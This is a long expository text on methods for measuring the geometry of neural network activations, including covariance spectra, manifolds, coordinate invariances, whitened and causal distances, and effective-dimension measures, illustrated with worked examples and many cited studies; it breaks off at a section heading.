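# Measuring the geometry of neural network representations

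## Activations as clouds of points, and what a measure of their structure must do

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the last list encodes the network's answer, such as a label for a photograph or the probabilities for the next word. To study the geometry of representations, researchers collect the intermediate lists for many inputs, treat each list as a point in space, and measure the shape the points form. They ask how widely the points spread, whether they lie near a flat or curved surface, how cleanly different kinds of input separate, and whether two networks arrange the same inputs similarly.

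Researchers were reading meaning from such arrangements before modern networks existed. In psychology, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the similarities among mental representations should match the similarities among their objects, though a representation need not resemble its object. *Renewing the respect for similarity* describes this as a second-order isomorphism. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, reviewed work that applied the idea to brain recordings. Also in neuroscience, James DiCarlo and David Cox published a 2007 paper that, as *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* recounts, framed object recognition as the untangling of curved surfaces, one per object. Machine learning reached the subject through data compression, with methods for flat surfaces dating from 1901 and a wave of methods for curved surfaces from 2000 onwards.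 Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, treated brains and artificial networks with one set of tools. The field still has few settled results, and *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes it as working through "overarching hypotheses supported by suggestive yet partial evidence".

### From inputs to a matrix

An input's activation at a layer is the list of numbers the layer's units produce when the network processes that input. The list has one number per unit, and the number of units, $d$, is the layer's width. Stacking the activations for $n$ inputs gives a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call the representation of those inputs at that layer. For example, a thousand photographs and a layer of 512 units give a 1,000 by 512 matrix. Row $i$ holds the whole layer's response to input $i$,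 and column $j$ holds one unit's response to every input.

The same model and inputs can yield different matrices, depending on how the activations are selected and arranged. A layer in a convolutional network (the classic design for images) produces a grid of positions with several channels at each. One can flatten the grid into a single row per image or give every position its own row, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that the two matrices treat spatial information differently. A language model has a separate activation for every token, meaning a word or a piece of one, so researchers must choose which tokens to use. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses the last token of a name such as "Lake of the Ozarks". *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) averages over the pieces of a word.

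The $d$ numbers in each row of the matrix are the coordinates of one point, and the rows together form a cloud. We can plot the cloud on paper if there are two units but not if there are 512. The formulas for distance and angle are the same in either case, so the cloud has a definite shape even when we can't draw it.

### The vocabulary, in two dimensions

A layer with two units might respond to four inputs with the activations (7, 6), (6, 7), (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their mean, averaged over the inputs for each unit, is (5, 5). Subtracting it leaves the deviations (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1).

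The covariance matrix records how the units vary around the mean, separately and together. Writing $x_i$ for the activation of input $i$ as a column and $\mu$ for the mean, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

Here each unit has variance 2.5, and the covariance between them is 2, because when one unit is above its mean the other is too. (Some software divides by $n-1$, which matters little for large $n$.)

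A direction is a vector $u$ of length one, and the variance of the cloud along it is $u^{\top}Cu$, the variance of the points after they are projected onto $u$. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the directions that $C$ only scales, so that $Cu=\lambda u$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction. In the example, the diagonal direction, proportional to (1, 1), has eigenvalue 4.5, and the direction across it, proportional to (1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.5, so the cloud is elongated along the diagonal. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions and ranks them by eigenvalue.

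A subspace is a flat region through the origin, spanned by some set of directions. The line of all points $(a, a)$ in the plane is an example. After centring, the four points lie close to that line, so one number per point would describe them fairly well.

A manifold looks flat when viewed closely enough but may curve as a whole. A circle is a manifold because a short enough piece of it is nearly straight, but a figure eight is not, because its crossing looks like an X at every magnification. Activations never form a manifold in this strict sense. Chung and Abbott note that noise and sparse sampling keep real neural data from meeting the mathematical definition, and they use "point-cloud manifold" for points presumed to come from an underlying manifold. Neuroscientists also use "manifold" for any low-dimensional subspace that holds most of the activity. *The geometry of cognition* (2026)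 tries to clarify this usage by distinguishing subspaces that an analysis defines operationally from manifolds whose geometry or topology is reproducible.

### A circle and a disc

Two clouds of points can have different shapes but the same covariance matrix. One example is a circle and a filled disc, both centred on the origin, with points spread evenly over each. By symmetry, the two coordinates in each cloud have equal variance and zero covariance. On a circle of radius 1, every point satisfies $x^2+y^2=1$, so each coordinate has variance 1/2. On a disc of radius $R$, the average squared distance from the centre is $R^2/2$, so each coordinate has variance $R^2/4$, which is also 1/2 when $R=\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

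The circle and the disc now have the same mean and the same covariance matrix, with both eigenvalues equal to 1/2. Any measure that uses only those quantities must give the two clouds the same value. Yet locating a point takes only one number on the circle, an angle, and two on the disc. The circle also has a hole in the middle, and half of the disc's points lie in that region, less than 1 from the centre.

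The gap between a surface's own dimension and the number of dimensions it occupies widens when the surface bends through more directions. Chung and Abbott consider neurons that respond to two stimulus variables. The responses lie on a two-dimensional surface, which may be so convoluted that it occupies many more dimensions. PCA finds the larger flat space that contains the surface, but finding the surface itself requires a nonlinear method.

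### The manifold hypothesis

The reason to expect a surface is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real-world data in a high-dimensional space concentrate near a manifold of much lower dimension (*Representation Learning*, 2012). Photographs are the usual example. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a point in 196,608 dimensions (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026), but almost every point in that space looks like static. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 dimensions for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Researchers extend the hypothesis from the data to the activations that a network computes from them.

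Stated this loosely, the hypothesis can hardly fail, since a curve with enough bends can pass through any finite set of points. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) makes it testable by fixing a dimension $k$, a maximum volume $V$ and a minimum reach $\tau$, then asking whether any manifold within those limits has a small mean squared distance to the data. The reach is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally close to all of it, and a tightly folded curve has a small reach. The paper's bound on the number of samples does not grow with the dimension of the surrounding space, but it contains a term $V/\tau^{k}$. With a reach of 0.1, that term grows tenfold for each extra dimension of the manifold. *Manifold learning* (2023) describes such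 results as not yet practically useful, because one must already know or estimate the dimension, reach and volume.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, used a cruder test to check whether token embeddings, the vectors with which a language model encodes its tokens before any further layer acts on them, lie on a manifold. On a $k$-dimensional manifold, the number of tokens within distance $r$ of a given token should grow roughly as $r^{k}$. This gives a straight line of slope $k$ on logarithmic axes, so a significant break in the slope is evidence against a manifold. They found highly significant breaks in all four open models they tested, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the local dimension varied a great deal from token to token. A tightly curved manifold could also cause a significant break at a single token, and the test did not cover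 the activations of later layers. Still, it seems unwise to assume that everything a model represents lies on a single smooth surface of fixed dimension. Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, argue that empirical data are more likely to lie near several manifolds than near one.

### Three things to measure

Before measuring a shape, one has to choose which points to include. The simplest choice is the whole cloud, meaning every row of the matrix, without labels. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) did this for video models on a set of short action clips. In one model, V-JEPA 2, an estimate of local dimension peaked in the middle layers and then fell sharply, while a measure of how evenly variance spreads across directions rose near the end. The two measures describe the same points but differ on where the representation is richest.

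A class manifold is the part of the cloud that comes from inputs with one label, such as all the photographs of dogs. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured class manifolds through the layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found that they became smaller and lower-dimensional towards the output. This shrinkage depended on the labels. It disappeared when they assigned the same images to classes at random, which left the whole cloud unchanged.

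A concept manifold is the curve or surface that activations trace as one concept varies. Modell defines a concept as a space of values, and its representation as a continuous map that sends different values to different points. An interval of years becomes a curve, the cycle of the week becomes a loop, and a rectangle of map coordinates becomes a sheet. Each of these shapes may bend through extra dimensions. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that activations for the positions of stars form a sphere.

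Unlike a class manifold, a concept manifold is usually not a subset of the rows. On Modell's model an activation is a sum,

$$x=\phi_1(z_1)+\dots+\phi_m(z_m)+\eta(\xi),$$

where each $z_j$ is the value of one concept, $\phi_j$ maps it into the space, and $\eta(\xi)$ covers everything else in the input. To isolate $\phi_1$, one has to average the other terms away or fit a regression. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" to get one point per weekday, then ran a smooth closed curve through the seven points. Nearly all of that curve is interpolation.

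Terms vary in the literature. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* uses "point-cloud manifold" for a concept word's activations across many contexts. This is closer to a class manifold, because the word stays fixed while the context changes.

Measures also differ in how many representations they take. A descriptor takes one matrix and returns a value, such as a dimension or a radius. A similarity score takes two matrices, usually from different layers or models, and returns a value for how alike they are. The matrices may have different widths, but their rows must come from the same network inputs and, for most scores, be in the same order. Shuffling the rows of one matrix moves no points, so any descriptor of its whole cloud stays the same, but a score that pairs the rows will usually drop sharply. Equal descriptors are therefore weak evidence of similarity.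 For example, the circle and the disc agree on every descriptor computed from covariance.

### Four tests for a measure

Software will return a number for any matrix. Whether the number is worth reporting depends on four things: definition, estimation, comparability and function.

The quantity being measured must be well defined. If each point on the circle is jittered slightly, the cloud looks two-dimensional at distances smaller than the jitter and like a curve at larger distances. Its dimension therefore has no single value until someone chooses a scale. The embeddings that Robinson and colleagues examined pose a similar problem, because their local dimension changes from token to token and no single dimension describes the whole cloud.

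To be a good estimate, the value computed from $n$ inputs must track the quantity being measured. Fifty centred points span at most 49 directions, so in a layer 4,096 units wide, at least 4,047 eigenvalues of the sample covariance are exactly zero, even if the activations would vary in more directions with more inputs. More data fixes this problem, but it won't correct an estimator that is biased at every feasible sample size.

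A measure is comparable across layers if a value of 12 in one layer means the same as 12 in another. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by ten makes every eigenvalue a hundred times larger but leaves the shape unchanged. A measure that is unaffected by such a rescaling has what Klabunde and colleagues call an invariance, and researchers disagree about which invariances are appropriate. Sample size can also affect comparability. The capacity that Cohen and colleagues compute, a count of how many class manifolds a linear classifier can separate per available dimension, depends on the number of images per class. They therefore emphasised the improvement over a null baseline with randomly shuffled labels.

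The function criterion is whether the number relates to what the network does. The common evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on frozen activations. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), for instance, reports that four descriptors of a layer correlate with how well probes perform there. A successful probe shows that information is available at a layer, but not that later layers use it. Researchers get stronger evidence from steering, where they alter an activation partway through the computation and observe the output.

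Findings about the weekday loop can depend on where in the model the activations are steered. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted curves to weekday activations and to the corresponding outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that distances along one closely matched distances along the other. In the same model, Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation around the loop at constant speed. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. The response was smoother when they steered near the output. They also tested whether the stretch between two weekdays encodes the time of day, using prompts about when a train leaves. Moving along the loop had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while a push of the same size in a direction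 outside the loop's plane shifted it by one to two hours.

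## Which coordinates and distances count

Rescaling a layer leaves the shape of its point cloud unchanged, but other changes of coordinates can alter the shape without changing the network's outputs. Part of a representation's geometry is therefore a matter of convention, and anyone who reports an angle or a distance has to decide which part.

### The same outputs from a different geometry

Suppose a layer produces the activation $h$, written as a column, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, replace $h$ with $Ah$, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The next layer then computes

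$$(WA^{-1})(Ah)=Wh,$$

which is what it computed before, so nothing downstream changes.

The geometry does change. Take two inputs with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0, and they are 1.41 apart. $A$ leaves the first unchanged and moves the second to (1, 1), which changes their cosine similarity to 0.71 and their distance to 1. Next-layer weights of (2, 3) give outputs of 2 and 3 from the original activations. The compensated weights, (2, 1), give the same outputs from the transformed activations.

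Applying $A$ changes the inner product of two activations $u$ and $v$ from $u^{\top}v$ to $u^{\top}A^{\top}Av$. $A$ preserves all angles and distances only if $A^{\top}A$ is the identity, which makes $A$ a rotation or reflection. The covariance matrix changes from $C$ to $ACA^{\top}$, so two networks with identical outputs can have differently shaped clouds of activations, one long and thin and the other round.

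Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in trained networks by inserting $A$ before the final classifier and $A^{-1}$ into the classifier's weights. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity of a pair of activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The overlap, meaning the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in either, averaged 0.72. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 members, so about 16% of neighbours changed, not the 28% that Cain infers. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, cosine similarity changed less, by 0.05 on average, and the overlap was the same. Stronger distortions had larger effects, and when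 $A$ stretched some directions twenty times as much as others, 37% of the photographs got a new nearest neighbour.

The unchanged predictions follow from the algebra, so the only new result from these experiments is the size of the distortion, which depends on the matrices Cain picked. The experiments don't show that training ever produces two networks that differ by such a matrix.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measures by the largest family of changes that leaves them unaffected. In this selection, each family also preserves everything in the rows above it.

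| Change to the activations | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Rank; whether directions share a subspace; the dimension of the overlap between two subspaces |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | Angles between directions; ratios of distances; how evenly variance spreads across directions |
| Rotation only | Lengths and distances |

Linear probes mostly belong in the first row, since a probe can absorb $A^{-1}$ into its weights. The usual penalty on large weights interferes with this, because the adjusted weights may be larger than the originals. Intrinsic dimension is also hard to place. A circle sheared into an ellipse is still one-dimensional, but the shear changes the distances between neighbours that the usual estimators rely on.

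### How much freedom a real network has

Cain put $A$ directly before a linear classifier, with no nonlinearity in between. In most other places, $A$ would be next to a nonlinearity, commonly ReLU, which replaces each unit's value with zero if it is negative. If the numbers entering ReLU are (1, −1), it returns (1, 0), and applying the matrix $A$ above leaves that point unchanged. If we instead fold $A$ into the weights before ReLU, the numbers entering are (0, −1) and ReLU returns (0, 0). The sheared network therefore needs an extra matrix that the original architecture has no place for. Reordering the units, or multiplying each by its own positive constant, gives the same result whether it is done before or after ReLU.

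In transformers, the design behind current language models, layers pass information through a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, typically by dividing an activation by its overall size. Adjusting the surrounding weights can compensate for a rotation of the whole stream, which preserves size, but not for a shear, which can change it.

Attention, the step that moves information between tokens, leaves much more freedom. It computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and uses only their dot product. Multiplying all the queries by any invertible $\Lambda$ and all the keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ leaves every dot product unchanged, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles among the keys. Yao and colleagues show that rotary position encoding, a common way to mark word order, reduces this freedom without removing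 it. They illustrate the problem this causes with KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff may work well in practice, but it could discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs.

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained set of weights is a fact about that model, but they want evidence that it is stable across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than a single run. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give some reason to expect stability. Even in a linear model, gradient descent converges first along the input directions with the most variance, so stretching the inputs changes the course of training while rotating them does not. They also plotted CIFAR-10 images on the first two principal components of the same layer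 in two networks with different random starting weights, and the two plots looked alike. One pair of plots is weak evidence, but together with the argument about training it makes studying distances up to rotation and overall scale reasonable.

### Whether single neurons are special

A rotation preserves every distance but mixes the units, so distances alone can't show whether the original units are worth studying as axes. For several years the common view was that they aren't, because networks represent more concepts than they have units, so each unit responds to several unrelated concepts. This is the main reason researchers train sparse autoencoders, which express activations using a larger set of directions.

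Several groups challenged that view in 2026, mostly by studying neurons in the narrow sense, the hidden units in a transformer's MLP blocks (the layers between attention steps). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons provide as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% of them have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis, and the figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job.

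Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked at what each neuron adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still have more than one role. One in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. This supports comparing directions between layers, though Yao and colleagues warn that equal width alone doesn't justify doing so.

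Other results limit how far this goes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step and raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, but they tested only one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Evidently, neurons can be readable even when a model needs many of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steer a model about as well as trained methods. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks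 Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components give more complete and more interpretable explanations of the image classifier AlexNet than neurons.

Even if Cammarata is right, the finding determines only which axes to use, not how to measure distances. A neuron in a recent language model typically multiplies two terms. If we make the second term ten times larger and the neuron's outgoing weights ten times smaller, the neuron still responds to the same inputs with the same effect. But if two inputs had activations of (1, 1) and (1, −1) on this neuron and another, the rescaling changes them to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.98.

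### The danger of ignoring too much

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once the layers are wide enough. Let $X$ and $Y$ be representations of the same $n$ inputs in layers of width $d$, both with rank $n$, which requires $d\ge n$. Suppose a score $s$ satisfies $s(XA,Z)=s(X,Z)$ for every invertible $A$ (activations are rows here, so $A$ multiplies on the right). Then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for any third representation $Z$.

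The rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so we can add $d-n$ more rows to get an invertible square matrix $X'$, and we can extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible, and $XA=Y$. Since multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the score, $X$ and $Y$ must have the same score. For example, with two units and two inputs, some invertible $A$ maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) to any two points that don't share a line through the origin.

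When $Z=X$, random noise of rank $n$ matches $X$ exactly as well as $X$ matches itself. This happens with fifty sentences in a layer of 4,096 units, but not with a thousand photographs in a layer of 512. Collecting more inputs than units avoids the problem, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images.

Kornblith and colleagues also object that such a score ignores how much variance each direction carries, a problem more data won't fix. Two networks that agree only in their largest components get the same score as two that agree only in their smallest. The researchers therefore recommend ignoring only rotation and uniform scaling, as their own score, CKA, does.

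The choice of which coordinates and distances count can by itself decide the answer to a scientific question. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that different models converge on a shared representation. Yao and colleagues note that if two representations count as the same whenever an invertible map relates them, convergence on a small sample is nearly guaranteed. If distances have to match exactly, models with different widths and objectives will generally not count as having converged.

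### Euclidean, whitened and causal distances

The main candidates for a distance all have the form

$$d_M(u,v)=\sqrt{(u-v)^{\top}M(u-v)},$$

and differ in the matrix $M$. Euclidean distance sets $M$ to the identity. It is unaffected by rotation, which makes it a sensible default for the residual stream, but it has no special standing among queries and keys.

Whitened distance, also called Mahalanobis distance, sets $M=C^{-1}$, the inverse of the activations' covariance. This rescales the cloud so that its variance is 1 in every direction. The four centred points from the introduction, (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), form a rectangle three times as long as it is wide, and whitening turns it into a square.

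When the activations $h$ become $Ah$, $C$ becomes $ACA^{\top}$, so the $A$s cancel and an invertible linear map leaves whitened distances unchanged. Cain therefore suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. But this invariance also gives whitened distances the weakness that Kornblith and colleagues identified. Whitening turns any three points in a plane that are not on one line into an equilateral triangle. More generally, it makes $n$ points that span $n-1$ directions equally far apart, whatever the network had learned about them.

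Even with plenty of data, whitening enlarges directions that may hold only noise. In Cain's digits network, the variances ran from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the lowest-variance direction about 49 times as much as the highest. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) works out the effect on CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in one space. The leading 95 of its 768 directions carry about two-thirds of an embedding's squared length before whitening and 95/768, or 12%, after it.

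In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) wanted a distance that reflects meaning. A language model takes the dot product of its final activation $\lambda$ with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$, then turns these scores into probabilities. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine which inner product is correct.

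Park and colleagues therefore added the requirement that causally separable concepts have orthogonal directions. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". An inner product that meets this requirement for all such pairs is called causal. To estimate it, they assumed that the values of the two concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The resulting estimate is $M=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, which is whitening again, but with the covariance of the word vectors instead of the activations.

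Final activations transform the opposite way from word vectors, so the matching distance between two of them uses $M=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ without the inverse. This distance equals the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the difference between their word scores. Two activations are close if the model scores words almost identically from both, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. This direct link to the output holds only at the last layer.

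The evidence that the causal inner product captures meaning is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on word vectors found no meaningful features unless the vectors were whitened first. That favours whitening, but it doesn't show that the covariance's particular eigenvectors matter. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this by carrying concept directions from one language to another, using either the true covariance or versions with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Over 17 models and four language pairs, the true covariance beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and the randomized versions beat it 51.0% of the time.

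Orthogonality is also weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality reported by Park and colleagues appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a value near zero means little without comparing it to the values for unrelated or deliberately scrambled concepts.

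## Effective dimension: how variance spreads across directions

Each covariance eigenvalue, divided by the sum of the eigenvalues, is the share of the variance along one principal direction. An effective dimension summarizes these shares in a single number, a count of the directions that carry variance.

### From eigenvalues to a count

The simplest count is the rank, the number of eigenvalues above zero. It is rarely informative, because an eigenvalue of 0.000001 adds as much to it as an eigenvalue of 4, and a little noise in every direction is enough to give a layer full rank. The participation ratio gives small eigenvalues less weight. Writing $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ for the shares, it is

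$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Effective rank treats the shares as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both formulas give $k$. Otherwise they usually give different values, and neither is more correct. For the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 22, so the participation ratio is 64/22, or 2.91. The eigenvalues' shares of the sum are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, with an entropy of 1.213, so the effective rank is $e^{1.213}$, or 3.36.

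Both are members of one family, called matrix entropy, which Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used to compare the layers of language models. The entropy of order $q$ is

$$S_q=\frac{1}{1-q}\log\sum_i p_i^{\,q}.$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes the logarithm of the effective rank, and at $q=2$ it is the logarithm of the participation ratio. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the largest shares, and $S_q$ never increases with $q$, so the participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank. The two differ most when the spectrum (the full list of eigenvalues) has a long tail of small values, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out.

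Eigenvalues often have a long tail. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that the eigenvalues of language model representations, in descending order, fall roughly as a power law, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, so researchers estimate the exponent $\alpha$ by fitting a line. A large exponent means that a few directions hold most of the variance. Unlike effective rank, the exponent doesn't count directions or depend on the layer's width.

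| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 and 100 | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 4,096 values falling as $1/i$ | 48 | 431 |
| 4,096 values falling as $1/i^2$ | 2.5 | 5.1 |

With an exponent of 1, the two counts differ by a factor of nine on the same spectrum, so it matters which one a paper reports. Papers don't use the names consistently. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) calls the entropy formula a participation ratio. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) computes effective rank from the singular values of the centred matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. That version gives 3.83 instead of 3.36 for the first row of the table.

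None of these measures can distinguish the circle from the disc described in the introduction, because the two have the same eigenvalues. Both have a participation ratio and an effective rank of 2, whereas nearest-neighbour estimators of dimension try to distinguish them. These eigenvalue-based measures also ignore the eigenvectors. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes about a related score that two layers can have identical spectra while their variance lies along entirely different directions.

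### Outlier dimensions

Adding one eigenvalue of 1,000 to the example brings both counts close to 1, although the other four directions haven't changed. If the direction with the most variance has a share $p_1$ of the total, then $\sum_i p_i^2$ is at least $p_1^2$, so the participation ratio can't exceed $1/p_1^2$. If that share is 90%, the participation ratio is at most about 1.23, however wide the layer is.

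Language models often have outlier dimensions, which are units whose values vary far more than those of other units. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations as large as 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in the middle layers of models like it, one or two principal components were enough to explain 50–90% of the variance. In Llama 3 8B and an OLMo model, the largest values were only 30 to 40, and reaching the same percentages took hundreds of components. This difference does not imply that the Llama and OLMo models represent hundreds of times as many things.

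*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder concentration of variance. The most variable unit held about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19%. A 9% share caps the participation ratio at 123, even in a layer with thousands of units. A useful check from the same paper is to clip the five most variable units at three standard deviations and recompute.

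The spread of variance also depends on the token's position in the text. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that one unit in Llama 3.1 held 32% of the variance at tokens in the content of the prompt. That share caps the participation ratio at 9.8, whereas the effective rank of a 4,096-unit layer could still be as high as 535. The outlier had little effect at the control token where the model's refusals and judgements were measured.

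### Centring, rescaling and sample size

Subtracting the mean before computing the eigenvalues can make a large difference. The four points in the introduction, (7, 6), (6, 7), (4, 3) and (3, 4), have eigenvalues of 4.5 and 0.5 after centring, and a participation ratio of 1.22. Without centring, the mean of (5, 5) adds 50 to the first eigenvalue and lowers the participation ratio to 1.02. The uncentred ratio mostly measures the cloud's distance from the origin rather than its spread, though that distance may be worth knowing.

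The participation ratio depends on the scale of each unit relative to the others, so multiplying every unit by ten leaves it unchanged, while multiplying only one unit by ten changes it. If the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 belong to four uncorrelated units, multiplying the last unit by ten raises its variance to 100 and lowers the participation ratio from 2.91 to 1.14. Dividing each original unit by its standard deviation instead raises the ratio to 4. In the Llama 3.1 measurements at the control token, this standardisation raised the ratio from 10.2 to 14.2. As the previous section explained, a network can often absorb the rescaling of a unit into the next layer's weights, so there is no special reason to treat either figure as the true one.

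Sample size causes a more predictable error. Suppose the centred activations $x_i$ all have about the same length $\ell$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is then the average of $(x_i^{\top}x_j)^2$ over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Pairs of different inputs carry information about the true spectrum. The self-pairs add about $\ell^4/n$ whatever the spectrum is. Since the squared sum of the eigenvalues is $\ell^4$, dividing gives

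$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}+\frac{1}{n}.$$

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived this relation with an extra term for the number of units recorded. That term matters in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only a few of the brain's neurons, but not when every unit in a layer is available. If the true value is 100, a hundred inputs give a measured value of 50, and a thousand give 91. The error also shrinks differences between layers. With a hundred inputs, layers with true values of 50 and 200 have measured values of 33 and 67, so a fourfold difference appears twofold.

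Their correction leaves out the terms that pair an input with itself. They tested it on Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, although it preserved the general rise and fall across layers. The corrected estimate stayed nearly constant as the sample grew. The usual formula may be good enough for finding the layer with the highest value, but probably not for comparing values from different papers.

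Noise raises the measured effective dimension because it adds variance in every direction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) encountered this problem when averaging each token's activations over a limited number of contexts. The variance across contexts, which determines how much noise remains in the averages, differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so the runs were not comparable. The paper corrected for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between the halves, where independent noise cancels on average.

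### The entropy valley in language models

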